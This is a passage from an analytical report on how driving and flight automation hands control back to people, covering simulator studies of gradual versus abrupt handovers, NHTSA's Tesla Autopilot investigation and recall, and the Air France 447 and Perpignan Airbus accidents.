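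The last drive in Lu's experiment shows how people can depend on one warning even after receiving another. The car issued a monitoring request before each of three crossings. At the third, pedestrians stepped out but no takeover request followed, as might happen if the sensors missed them. The researchers had told drivers that the car would request a takeover only if it detected the danger. Most drivers braked, but later than when they had received both requests. Their minimum time to collision averaged 1.98 seconds, compared with 2.91 seconds at the last crossing with both requests.

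Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had expected a takeover request.

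## Do gradual handovers improve control and understanding?

The experiments on early warnings all ended in an abrupt handover. Other researchers, mostly using driving simulators, have tested whether drivers do better when the car gives up steering gradually or continues to share it, rather than handing over abruptly. Supporters of gradual handovers expect three benefits, which may not occur together: steadier steering after the takeover, safer distances without slower reactions, and a clearer idea of who is in control.

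Studies also differ in what they compare with an abrupt handover. In some, the steering motor's authority fades until the driver steers alone. In others, it drops partway as soon as the driver intervenes, then stays at that level. A good result for the second design is evidence for sharing control, but not necessarily for withdrawing the automation gradually.

### Steering after the takeover

Drivers can steer unsteadily after a takeover even if they were already watching the road, so an early warning alone won't solve the problem. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, added a stage between automatic and manual driving in which the steering motor keeps helping the driver through haptic shared control. In their simulator experiments, the steering wheel's turning speed was significantly more stable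 with this stage than without it.

*Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars*, a French simulator study, compared four ways of getting past an obstacle, on straight roads and in curves:

- The car moved gradually from automatic to shared control, then back to automatic control once it had passed the obstacle.
- The car moved gradually from automatic to manual control.
- The car switched from automatic to manual control at once.
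- The car stayed in automatic control and the driver had to override it.

Drivers steered better with the two gradual transitions than with the abrupt switch or the override, and rated them more highly. The motor and the driver divided the steering torque as intended, with drivers applying more as the motor applied less. In the version that returned to automatic control, the driver never had to steer alone. That may work when the car needs help with a single obstacle, but it won't work when the car has reached the end of the roads it can handle.

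Van Dintel's (2019) master's thesis at Delft, *Highly Automated Driving*, tested a different design under time pressure. It analysed data from 30 drivers aged 22 to 62 in a simulator on a moving platform. The car drove itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a straight motorway while the driver played Angry Birds on a touchscreen. About every two minutes, a stationary vehicle appeared ahead. The car beeped and flashed an icon either five or seven seconds before it would hit the vehicle, and the driver had to steer around it through the next lane. Each driver did this ten times with an abrupt handover and ten times with haptic shared control.

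In both versions, the car kept steering until the driver pressed the brake or applied more than 2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. Either action also ended speed control. In the abrupt version, all steering help ended too. In the shared version, the steering motor became weaker but still guided the driver through the lane change, and it stayed on until the driver switched it off or returned to automatic driving.

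With guidance, drivers' paths varied less and their peak sideways acceleration was lower. But van Dintel measured variation around each driver's own average path, and the motor always pulled the car towards the same planned lane change. That pull would have made each driver's paths more alike even if the driver had not regained control any faster.

An earlier experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda, which van Dintel describes, came closer to a true gradual handover. The motor's strength fell steadily after the driver began to steer. The car held its position in the lane better than one that stopped steering as soon as it issued the takeover request. But the researchers found no significant benefit over an abrupt handover in which the car waited for the driver to act. Some of the advantage of gradual handovers may therefore come from the car not giving up steering too early. An abrupt handover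 that follows Regulation 157 also avoids this mistake, because the car must check that the driver is ready.

If a car hands over control gradually, the best rate may depend on the driver. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, tested this with 26 people in a real car. The car drove itself at 36 km/h in a test area, and the driver took over while either staying in the lane or changing lanes. In one version, the motor's torque faded by a fixed 2.5 newton metres per second. The other version adapted to the driver's attention, physical state and steering. It guided the wheel actively while the driver's control was poor, then made only small corrections until the takeover was complete.

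With the adaptive version, drivers' steering settled after an average of 4.4 seconds in both tasks, compared with about 8 seconds with the fixed fade. Steering was also more consistent. These times run from the request until the steering first became stable, so they aren't comparable with the reaction times given earlier, which end at the driver's first deliberate input.

Both of these handovers were gradual, so the experiment can't show whether either is better than an abrupt one. The participants also knew before the adaptive runs that the steering would give them feedback, which may have prepared them for it. Still, the result is evidence against withdrawing automation on a fixed timetable, at least when the car can measure how well the driver is coping.

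### Safety margins and reaction time

In the Delft experiment, drivers with guidance moved out of the stationary vehicle's path with more time left before a collision than drivers without it, but passed the vehicle with less room to the side. The drivers without guidance turned more sharply.

Van Dintel suspects that the motor's planned path caused the smaller gap. The planned lane change always took four seconds, but with five seconds' notice, drivers took about two seconds to react and had only three left. In an illustrative case with 3.5-metre lanes, vehicles 1.8 metres wide, and a planned path shaped like half a cosine wave, a completed lane change would leave 1.7 metres between the vehicles. After three seconds, the planned path would have moved the car only 3 metres sideways, leaving a gap of 1.2 metres. This example shows how a smooth path can be too slow for an emergency. Drivers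 who wanted more room had to push against the motor, and the opposing torques were larger with five seconds' notice than with seven.

The gap was also smaller with seven seconds' notice, when the planned lane change had time to finish or nearly finish, so timing is probably not the whole explanation. Without guidance, some drivers who had seven seconds went past the centre of the next lane, presumably to leave more room. With guidance, the motor would have pulled them back towards the centre.

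Drivers reacted in about 2 seconds on average when they had five seconds' notice and in about 2.6 seconds when they had seven. The type of handover made no overall difference to reaction time, as expected, because the car behaved identically in both versions until the driver intervened.

The collisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. Drivers drove through the stationary vehicle in four of 300 abrupt handovers and in one of 300 with shared control. In all five cases the driver had failed to react in time, so guidance that began only when the driver acted had little chance to help. Even if the two kinds of handover were equally risky, five collisions would split four to one or more unevenly three times in eight. Van Dintel also replaced the results from these five cases with the average of the same driver's other results, so the comparison of safety margins leaves out the worst outcomes.

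A fault in the experiment showed how much the drivers relied on the beep. In 45 of the 150 abrupt handovers that should have given seven seconds' notice, the request came two seconds late. The stationary vehicle was already ahead, but the drivers did nothing until the beep. A change in the steering forces would not have alerted these drivers, because their hands were not on the wheel.

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested input mixing with 32 drivers aged 22 to 34. In a simulator, the car followed another vehicle along a misty urban road until the automation disengaged. The vehicle in front braked as hard as it could, either at the moment of the takeover request or one second later. Drivers either got full control immediately or shared the steering and pedals equally with the automation. A voice and a coloured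 display told them which arrangement applied.

Shared control increased the smallest time to collision in both situations, even though drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they expected the machine to help. But when the vehicle in front braked at the same moment as the request, the results varied much more between drivers. The smallest time to collision rose by more than 0.2 seconds for 26 drivers, changed little for five and fell for one. That driver braked 0.8 seconds sooner than with full manual control, but less effectively, and reported a much heavier workload. Several drivers crashed with shared control in these urgent situations.

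The machine's half of the commands came from a recording of an experienced driver, which remained available even when the scenario represented a sensor failure. A car that had really lost its sensors might be unable to give useful commands. The experiment supports keeping competent help available, but it doesn't test withdrawing that help gradually, because the machine's share stayed at half throughout.

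### When the driver starts the handover

In most research on handovers, the car asks the driver to take over, but a driver may also decide to do so out of boredom or because something looks wrong. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) compared the two cases at the University of Leeds. Sixteen people aged 27 to 45 each completed 12 handovers in a desktop simulator. Before each one, the car drove itself for five minutes while the driver searched a laptop screen for arrows pointing upwards.

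In some trials, a recorded voice then asked the driver to take over. In others, the driver had to start the handover after completing 280 searches. Either way, the driver held the wheel and pressed a button when ready, with no time limit. The car then used one of four handover strategies. The initial stage lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds, and then the driver had to change lanes.

| Strategy | Steering help at first | Steering help during the lane change |
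|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | None |
| Delayed | Strong help with keeping to the lane | None |
| Delayed-assisted | Strong help with keeping to the lane | Resistance if another vehicle was in the blind spot |
| Assisted | Help to avoid leaving the lane | Resistance if another vehicle was in the blind spot |

Drivers who started the handover themselves took an average of 9.5 seconds to press the button after stopping their searches, while drivers who heard the voice took 5 seconds. Those who started it themselves also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button. Maggi and colleagues interpret this as the drivers checking that they were ready.

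Under the same strong guidance, drivers who had started the handover applied 46% more steering torque than drivers whom the car had asked to take over. When the car gave little or no help, the difference was small and not significant. Maggi and colleagues therefore recommend strong guidance only for handovers that the car starts. They say that reducing the driver's authority in handovers that the driver starts harms performance and comfort, although drivers' comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of handover.

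During the lane change, crashes were 50% less common when the initial stage had lasted 15 seconds than when it had lasted 2 seconds. Drivers may have benefited from more time at the wheel rather than from a slow withdrawal, because the 15-second stages included the immediate strategy, in which drivers steered without help throughout. The simulator also gave them a poor view to the side, so they had to work out from the resistance in the wheel that another vehicle was there.

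The delayed strategy was a later but still abrupt handover, going from strong help to none. When the car started the handover this way, half the drivers kept their lane less steadily afterwards. Maggi and colleagues suggest that these drivers thought the car was still in charge and then struggled when it stopped helping. They conclude that drivers did better overall with more gradual handovers, but this is tentative because the study had only 16 drivers and several versions of each handover.

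The table below gives the main results of the six studies. A dash means the outcome is not among that study's main results.

| Study | Comparison | Steering stability | Safety margins and reaction time | Understanding of who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues, simulator | Shared stage or none | Steadier with the shared stage | — | — |
| *Obstacle avoidance in highly automated cars*, simulator | Two gradual transitions, an abrupt one and an override | Better with gradual transitions | — | — |
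| Van Dintel, simulator, 30 drivers | Continued guidance or abrupt release once the driver intervened | Less variation with guidance | Earlier escape from the obstacle's path but a smaller gap; no overall difference in reaction time | — |
| Lv and colleagues, real car, 26 drivers | Adaptive help or a fixed fade | Settled in 4.4 s with adaptive help and about 8 s with the fade | — | — |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulator, 32 drivers | Equal sharing or full manual control | — | Longer smallest time to collision with sharing, but later braking | — |
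| Maggi and colleagues, simulator, 16 drivers | Four strategies, started by the car or the driver | Half the drivers less steady after delayed help when the car started the handover | Fewer crashes after 15 s at the wheel than after 2 s | No difference in perceived authority between strategies |

### Whether drivers know who is steering

Of these six studies, only the Leeds experiment has a main result on whether drivers understood who was in control. After three trials with each strategy, drivers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much steering authority they had had before the lane change. Their average rating was 5.1, so they thought they had more authority than the car. The ratings did not differ significantly between the four strategies, even though the car gave strong help in two and none in another.

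Drivers nevertheless resisted strong guidance when they had started the handover and relied on it more when the car had started it. Maggi and colleagues suggest that drivers sensed the division of authority through their movements but couldn't report it accurately afterwards. They also consider a simpler explanation, that drivers thought authority belonged to whoever had started the handover. If so, drivers were responding partly to who had started the handover and not only to the motor's actions.

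Either explanation counts against the idea that sharing control makes the division of authority obvious. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the strategies. Drivers also felt the guidance through a gaming wheel and had no sense of the car's motion, so they had less information than they would in a real car.

Abbink expects drivers to learn about the machine's limits by feeling its forces. In the debate published by de Winter and colleagues, he argues that this makes drivers more aware of the road and the system's mode, and helps them judge how far to trust the system. De Winter replies that the forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so drivers can't rely on them to tell whether the system is on.

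The spring-like motor described earlier shows how both can be right. In the motorway bend, the motor initially supplied 1.6 newton metres, and a driver who wanted to stay in the lane had to replace all of it within four seconds. Suppose the same fade happens on a straight road while the driver holds the wheel half a degree away from the software's reference angle. At its full stiffness of 0.8 newton metres per degree, the motor pulls with 0.4 newton metres, so the whole fade removes a quarter as much force as it did in the bend.

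In a simulation by Zwaan, changing the motor's stiffness affected neither the steering angle nor the torques when a virtual driver and the controller had the same target angle. When their targets differed, a stiffer motor moved the wheel towards the controller's target. But if the virtual driver stiffened in response, the wheel stayed where it was and the opposing torques grew.

Drivers therefore learn how much authority a spring-like motor has mainly by steering against it. If they feel no force, they may be steering as the automation would, or the motor may have stopped assisting. They could turn the wheel slightly to find out, but only if they already suspected that something had changed. With the extra path-following torque in Zwaan's controller, a driver who steers as the automation would can feel some force in a bend, but almost none on a straight road.

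The same difficulty arises with speed. De Winter points out that a driver coasting towards a traffic light has released the accelerator and so can't feel any forces on it. He also cites a road study as evidence that the lights and warnings in Volvo's Pilot Assist increase workload compared with manual driving, so making up for weak forces with more displays may increase it too.

Even strong forces don't convey everything the driver needs to know. In *Complementing Haptic Shared Control with visual feedback for obstacle avoidance*, Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues accept that steering torques communicate what the automation is doing now, but argue that they can't convey the limits that the road and other vehicles will soon impose. A driver may need to know those limits to judge an overtaking manoeuvre. Abbink and Petermeijer are among the co-authors, so this objection doesn't come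 from opponents of shared control. In the motorway example, a driver who felt the wheel weaken might steer more firmly but wouldn't know that the camera was about to lose the lane markings.

A gradual handover therefore still needs an announcement, at least on a straight road. The car could use a tone and a message to signal that help is ending, while the driver feels from the changing force how much work they have to take on. The six studies mainly varied how authority passed to the driver, not how the car announced it, so they can't show how much a fading force adds to a good announcement, or whether drivers would notice the fade without an announcement.

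### When the driver and the motor disagree

Disagreement makes the motor's authority easier to feel, but it can also annoy drivers. Even so, in the test-track comparison mentioned earlier, drivers passing close to a parked car preferred shared control to traded control. Petermeijer, Abbink, de Winter and two colleagues ran both systems on the same control algorithm, so neither had better software. De Winter and colleagues cited the work in 2022 as a manuscript in preparation.

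Drivers who disagreed with the car's path had to take over completely under traded control, or push against the motor under shared control. Petermeijer says that either experience could be annoying enough to make people stop using a system.

The parked car example also shows how sharing could prevent mode confusion. A driver who wants half a metre more room may not intend to end automatic steering, but under traded control the correction ends it. If the driver then relaxes, expecting the car to keep steering, nobody is steering. Under shared control, the same correction doesn't change the mode. This advantage depends on the system staying on. The test-track result also concerns which system drivers preferred, not whether they understood it.

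De Winter's example of a conflict was overtaking. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) compared shared control with a conventional Level 2 system in this manoeuvre. Shared control was safer and better accepted, and users rated it more usable and satisfying. The researchers attribute part of the benefit to longer and smoother transitions. Conflicts over overtaking therefore don't have to make shared control worse, although a system designed for overtaking may handle them better than an ordinary lane-keeping system.

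Conflicts still matter in less favourable situations. Mars and others, cited by Maggi and colleagues, found that changing the level of haptic authority can reduce acceptance and create conflicts over control of the steering. This is a particular concern for gradual handovers, because they change the level of authority by design. A driver who has just got used to the motor's resistance may push too hard once it weakens.

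The evidence on trust is less direct. De Winter cites a 1996 study in which drivers found the counterforce on an accelerator pedal uncomfortable, and the survey in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control. The survey can't show that sharing itself makes drivers trust a system less, because lane-keeping and cruise control do different jobs and one may work better than the other. In the Delft experiment, where shared and traded control did the same job, drivers rated them about equally satisfying and useful.

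Engineers can reduce this resistance by letting the driver's steering torque change the car's planned path, as *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* proposes for movements within the lane. A faster planned lane change might similarly have suited drivers in the Delft study who had only five seconds' notice.

However, less resistance could make it harder for the driver to tell whether the motor is still helping. The better the car predicts and follows the driver's wishes, the less force the driver feels. A designer who removes most conflicts may therefore need to rely more on lights, sounds or messages to show who is in control.

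Some steering conflicts are also worth keeping. Van Dintel notes that an opposing torque is just a hindrance if the driver understands the situation and steers correctly. But a driver who has just looked up from a game may choose the wrong manoeuvre, and the car might then prevent a crash by resisting or even overruling the driver. To do this safely, the car would have to determine whether its steering or the driver's was correct, which is difficult to guarantee when the automation is handing over because it has reached its limits.

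### Short tests with attentive volunteers

These experiments gave drivers far more practice at handovers than they would get on the road. The Delft drivers did 20 in about an hour, and those in Zhou's study did 10 in roughly 20 minutes. Drivers who met an obstacle every two minutes had good reason to expect another. In everyday driving, months might pass between difficult handovers, and the driver might have forgotten how the steering wheel feels during a gradual one.

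The tests were also too short to show whether sharing control keeps drivers attentive over time. The volunteers knew that researchers were watching, and the Delft drivers had practised both kinds of handover before the main drives. Practice makes the comparison fairer, but it can hide the confusion drivers have when they first use a system.

Most of the drivers were fairly young. The oldest driver in Zhou's study was 34, and the oldest in Maggi's was 45. Older drivers may respond more slowly and find it harder to resist a strong motor. The adaptive steering in Lv's study worked well in a real car, but the tests covered only normal driving at 36 km/h, not emergencies or motorway speeds.

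All these experiments also involved cars, but designers use input mixing for remotely operated robots too. A driver can sometimes detect a change in authority from the way the car turns, even if the steering wheel feels the same. The operator of a distant robot usually can't feel it move and may have only a camera image to go by, so results from cars could overstate how easily operators notice that the automation's control is decreasing.

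## What happens when only part of the automation switches off

When a steering motor fades out, the driver takes over one task gradually. Automation can also switch off one function entirely and keep the others running. Engineers have a reason to build this partial disengagement into cars and aircraft, because an operator who has just lost one kind of help would seem to need the rest even more.

Each combination of function states is another mode for the operator to recognise. A system that always switches two functions on and off together has two modes. If each function can switch separately, there are four, and if one of them can also pause, there are six.

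### When the steering stops but the cruise control doesn't

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, a form of adaptive cruise control, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. The closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because they had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups. A longer document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the fatal crashes in each group.

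| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | None listed |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | None listed |

The frontal collisions mostly involved inattentive drivers and hazards that Autopilot did not deal with. In 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

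In the third group, the driver either turned the wheel hard enough to override Autosteer or made several smaller movements that changed the car's direction. Autosteer switched off, but the cruise control kept the car moving at its set speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, using video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. In 43, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The evidence for the other 56 is mainly Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for only some.

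NHTSA says only that these drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off. A data log can record the force on the steering wheel but not what the driver believed, so someone who took over on purpose and then steered badly might leave a similar record. Still, it would be odd for so many drivers to take over deliberately and then run off the road within five seconds. NHTSA attributes this to inattention combined with Autopilot's design.

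A small movement of the wheel can cause such a crash. The car in the earlier motorway example had 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If the driver's nudge leaves it pointing one degree off course at 108 km/h, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and crosses the line after 1.6 seconds. At half a degree, it takes 3.2 seconds.

Meanwhile the car holds its speed, so a driver who isn't watching the road has little reason to suspect a change. If the cruise control had switched off as well, the car would have begun to slow down, and the driver might have felt it. If the car slowed by one metre per second every second, after four seconds it would be travelling at about 94 km/h instead of 108, with a quarter less kinetic energy in a crash. But a car that slows unexpectedly in fast traffic may be hit from behind, and the slowing would annoy a driver who only wanted to avoid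 a pothole.

### Steering that gives way and comes back

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and if they steered anyway, Autosteer switched off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended their lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

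The two designs differ most after the driver stops steering. Suppose a driver moves over slightly to leave more room for a lorry, then relaxes:

| | Steering override cancels Autosteer | Steering override pauses lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| While the driver turns the wheel | Driver steers, car controls speed | Driver steers, car controls speed |
| After the driver relaxes | Nobody steers, car controls speed | Car steers and controls speed |
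| What a driver who noticed no change has to do | Realise it and steer before the car leaves its lane | Nothing, if the car can still detect the lane |

Pausing therefore protects drivers who have lost track of the mode, because the car returns to the mode they think it is in. Haptic shared control had the same advantage in the parked car example. Under UN Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible for control in both designs.

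A driver who has learned that automated steering always resumes after a pause may relax too soon the one time it doesn't, perhaps because the lane markings disappeared during the pause. The car therefore still needs to show clearly that steering is paused, and to alert the driver if it can't resume.

NHTSA's comparison shows how the systems behave, but not that drivers of rival cars have fewer accidental overrides. Crash counts can't show this either. Tesla's automatic crash data mostly covers crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report crashes. NHTSA therefore gave weight to the circumstances of individual crashes instead of simply comparing crash rates.

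### The recall and the query that followed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. The recall text, as copied in VehicleFlaws' *Recall 23V838000*, includes the risk that a driver "fails to recognize when Autosteer is canceled or not engaged". This is mode confusion, the term NHTSA's closing summary uses for one of the problems the recall was meant to reduce. The remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the planned changes included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly misused it.

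On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a recall query to find out whether the update had worked. The opening summary, also titled *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

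NHTSA also ran its own tests. With the camera covered, testers found no difference in when the driver warnings began before and after the update, according to the agency's letter to Tesla, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Those warnings are meant to keep drivers attentive. The result doesn't show whether drivers with the new alerts are better at noticing that Autosteer has switched off.

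By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows how many cars have the new software, but not how well it works.

### What drivers expect to stay on

A driver who notices an override still has to know what it switched off. Kim (2024) compared the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Delft. The cars differed in how drivers switch adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance on and off. Even pressing the brake pedal has different effects in different brands and models, so a driver who learns the rules in one car may be wrong about the next.

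Kim then asked 838 licensed drivers, most of them in the United States and Britain, to imagine using a Level 2 car. They had to say who would mainly perform each task after the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel. The table shows the percentage who said the driver would.

| What the driver does | Steering | Distance from the vehicle ahead | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 77% | 85% | 87% |
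| Turns the steering wheel | 94% | 47% | 46% |
| Presses the accelerator | 56% | 73% | 86% |

The 56% comes from Kim's chart and agrees with her statistical model, although she mistakenly assigns it to the car in her text. Either way, people disagreed about who steers after the driver presses the accelerator. They were also almost evenly split on who controls the speed after the driver turns the wheel, the change that preceded the Autopilot crashes. Few chose "I don't know", so people on both sides seemed sure of their answers.

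Either expectation can be correct, because manufacturers have made different choices. Slightly more than half of these drivers expect the cruise control to stay on after a steering override, and nearly half expect it to switch off, so either design would surprise many of them. The brake pedal is easier to design for, since most people already expect it to switch off all the automation.

Respondents expected the car to keep doing more at Level 3. 23% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel after turning it, and 34% said the same about after pressing the brake. A takeover request produced much more agreement. More than 92% said the driver would then be responsible for steering, distance and speed alike. This supports de Winter's preference for a single announced step, at least as a rule people can understand without training.

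The survey tested expectations, not behaviour, and only 284 of the 838 respondents had ever used lane-keeping assistance. Respondents also knew from the question that the driver had turned the wheel to override the car's steering, which the drivers in the Autopilot crashes may not have realised they had done. In Plum and Shi's terms, almost everyone in the survey knew what the mode required, but the survey did not test whether they would notice that the mode had become active.

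### Three laws for the same stick

Pilots of Airbus aircraft face a more complicated kind of partial disengagement. On an A330 or A320, the pilot flies with a sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers follow one of three main sets of rules, which Airbus calls control laws, and change to another when faults leave them without the data they need.

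The French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) describes the A330's laws in its 2012 report on Air France flight 447. Two terms help to explain them. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, which people on board feel as being pressed into their seats or lifted out of them.

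| Law | What moving the stick commands | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A load factor in pitch and a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | The same as in normal law | A limit on load factor, sometimes reduced forms of other limits, and a stall warning |
| Alternate 2 | A load factor in pitch, but the roll controls directly | Much the same as alternate 1, with some versions keeping less |
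| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | No limits, only a stall warning |

The most important change is the loss of stall protection. In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back and the computers will keep the angle of attack below the point where the wing stalls. In alternate law, the same movement can stall the aircraft. The stick looks the same in both laws, so pilots can easily make mode errors. Code7700, a website written by a pilot, suggests that having separate laws may be part of the problem, because pilots learn that the aircraft can't stall in normal law and spend practically all their time in it. This is one pilot's opinion, but it fits what Sarter and Woods found about modes that crews rarely see.

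### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The plane's computers normally compare three speed readings and reject one that disagrees with the others. This time the readings disagreed too much for the computers to rely on any of them.

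The autopilot and autothrust switched off, and the flight controls went from normal law to a version of alternate 2. The BEA reconstructed the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders:

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot and autothrust switch off, the law changes and the displayed speed soon collapses | One copilot takes control and raises the nose |
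| 11 s | Speeds are still unreliable | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
| 13–20 s | Messages replace one another on the screen | He reads them out in a disorganised way |
| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again, at 223 knots | He has asked for a descent several times, and the pilot flying has lowered the nose a little |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The pilot flying selects take-off thrust and raises the nose again |
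| About 97 s | The speeds become invalid, the warning stops and the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain comes back |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea | |

Everyone on board died. The BEA's list of causes centres on the loss of reliable speeds, the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. The list does not include partial disengagement, but the report describes several problems with the functions that remained and with how the aircraft indicated the change.

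A loud, clear alarm signaled the autopilot's handover, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeed measurements, the change that had caused all the others. The pilots instead saw a series of consequences, and messages replaced one another so quickly that they were hard to interpret. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

One message did mention the new law, but it read "PROT LOST", which suggests that all the protections had gone, though the limit on load factor was still working. To tell which version of alternate law was active, the crew would have had to notice a small red flag beside the speed scale and know what it meant.

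The stick also worked differently in roll and pitch. In roll, it now moved the control surfaces directly, so the pilot had to make constant small corrections in the turbulence. In pitch, the computers still held the flight path, and the aircraft needed hardly any input. The pilot made large movements in roll and fairly strong nose-up movements at the same time. One of the BEA's hypotheses is that he had difficulty combining the two kinds of control.

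The remaining pitch automation may also have hidden the approaching stall. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who keeps level while losing speed has to pull the stick further and further back, which serves as a warning. In this version of alternate law, the computers make that correction, so if the thrust is too low, the aircraft can slow down and stall without anyone touching the stick. The BEA says the missing cue could have contributed to the pilot not noticing the approaching stall. Such a cue is the kind of continuous feedback through the controls that Abbink wants automation to preserve.

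The automatic trim also kept working. Trim adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, so that the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the stick off centre. As the pilot continued to command nose-up, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

### Help that came back by itself

The flight directors are a pair of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. When the speed readings became unreliable, the bars vanished, but the flight directors stayed switched on. The bars reappeared whenever enough of the data agreed again, sometimes in a different mode, whereas the crew had to press a button to re-engage the autopilot or autothrust.

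The BEA questions whether the bars should have come back automatically. Bars that disappear and then return seem to have passed a reliability check. They are green and sit in the middle of the display, and they may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up despite the stall warning. To find out which mode they were in, he would have had to read a small label while struggling to control the aircraft.

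The bars' influence on him is uncertain. The flight recorder did not capture what they showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it, according to AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). Even a perfect reconstruction couldn't show whether he was following the bars or ignoring them.

Automatic resumption looks helpful in NHTSA's comparison of cars but harmful on Air France 447, and much of the difference comes from why the automation was interrupted. When a driver nudges the wheel, the car still has good data and can return to the same lane. On Air France 447, bad data caused the interruption, and the guidance could return in a different mode. A system that resumes by itself therefore needs to check that the original problem has ended, and to resume in the mode the operator remembers.

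The stall warning also stopped and restarted. The computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. A pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that he should raise the nose, when he needed to lower it.

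### The check flight at Perpignan

An earlier accident shows what can happen when a function switches off but its last setting remains. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 was on a check flight near Perpignan, France. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the BEA's findings in detail.

Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and later froze, leaving two of them stuck at angles typical of cruising flight. The flight controls remained in normal law, but the stall protection could no longer work. This first failure triggered no warning, and the crew did not know about it.

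The pilots then slowed the aircraft to see the protection operate. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper on the BEA's investigation, says they were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. The manual requires the crew to do this test at 10,000 feet or higher and to decide beforehand how to stop it if something goes wrong. The pilots began at about 4,000 feet and did not review the speed limits. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited for the computers to intervene.

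As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser fully nose-up. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which was still working, set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. The aircraft rolled and pitched violently, and its speed readings disagreed so much that the computers switched to direct law.

Direct law has no automatic trim, so the stabiliser stayed where the computers had left it. The full thrust also pushed the nose up, and the captain could not hold it down even with the stick fully forward. A message on the main displays read "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", meaning the crew should move the stabiliser by hand. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, none of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted to it or touched the trim wheel. FlightGlobal adds that the pitch controls changed again, to alternate law, when the crew retracted the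 landing gear. The aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

The Air France 447 crew also had to deal with a leftover setting. When the autothrust disconnected, the thrust stayed locked at its last value, but a flashing message and a repeated chime signalled this, and the crew released the lock within about 20 seconds. The Perpignan crew had a text message and faced a much more violent emergency. The difference in how the two crews responded is only suggestive, because the situations had little else in common.

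### Would switching everything off have been safer?

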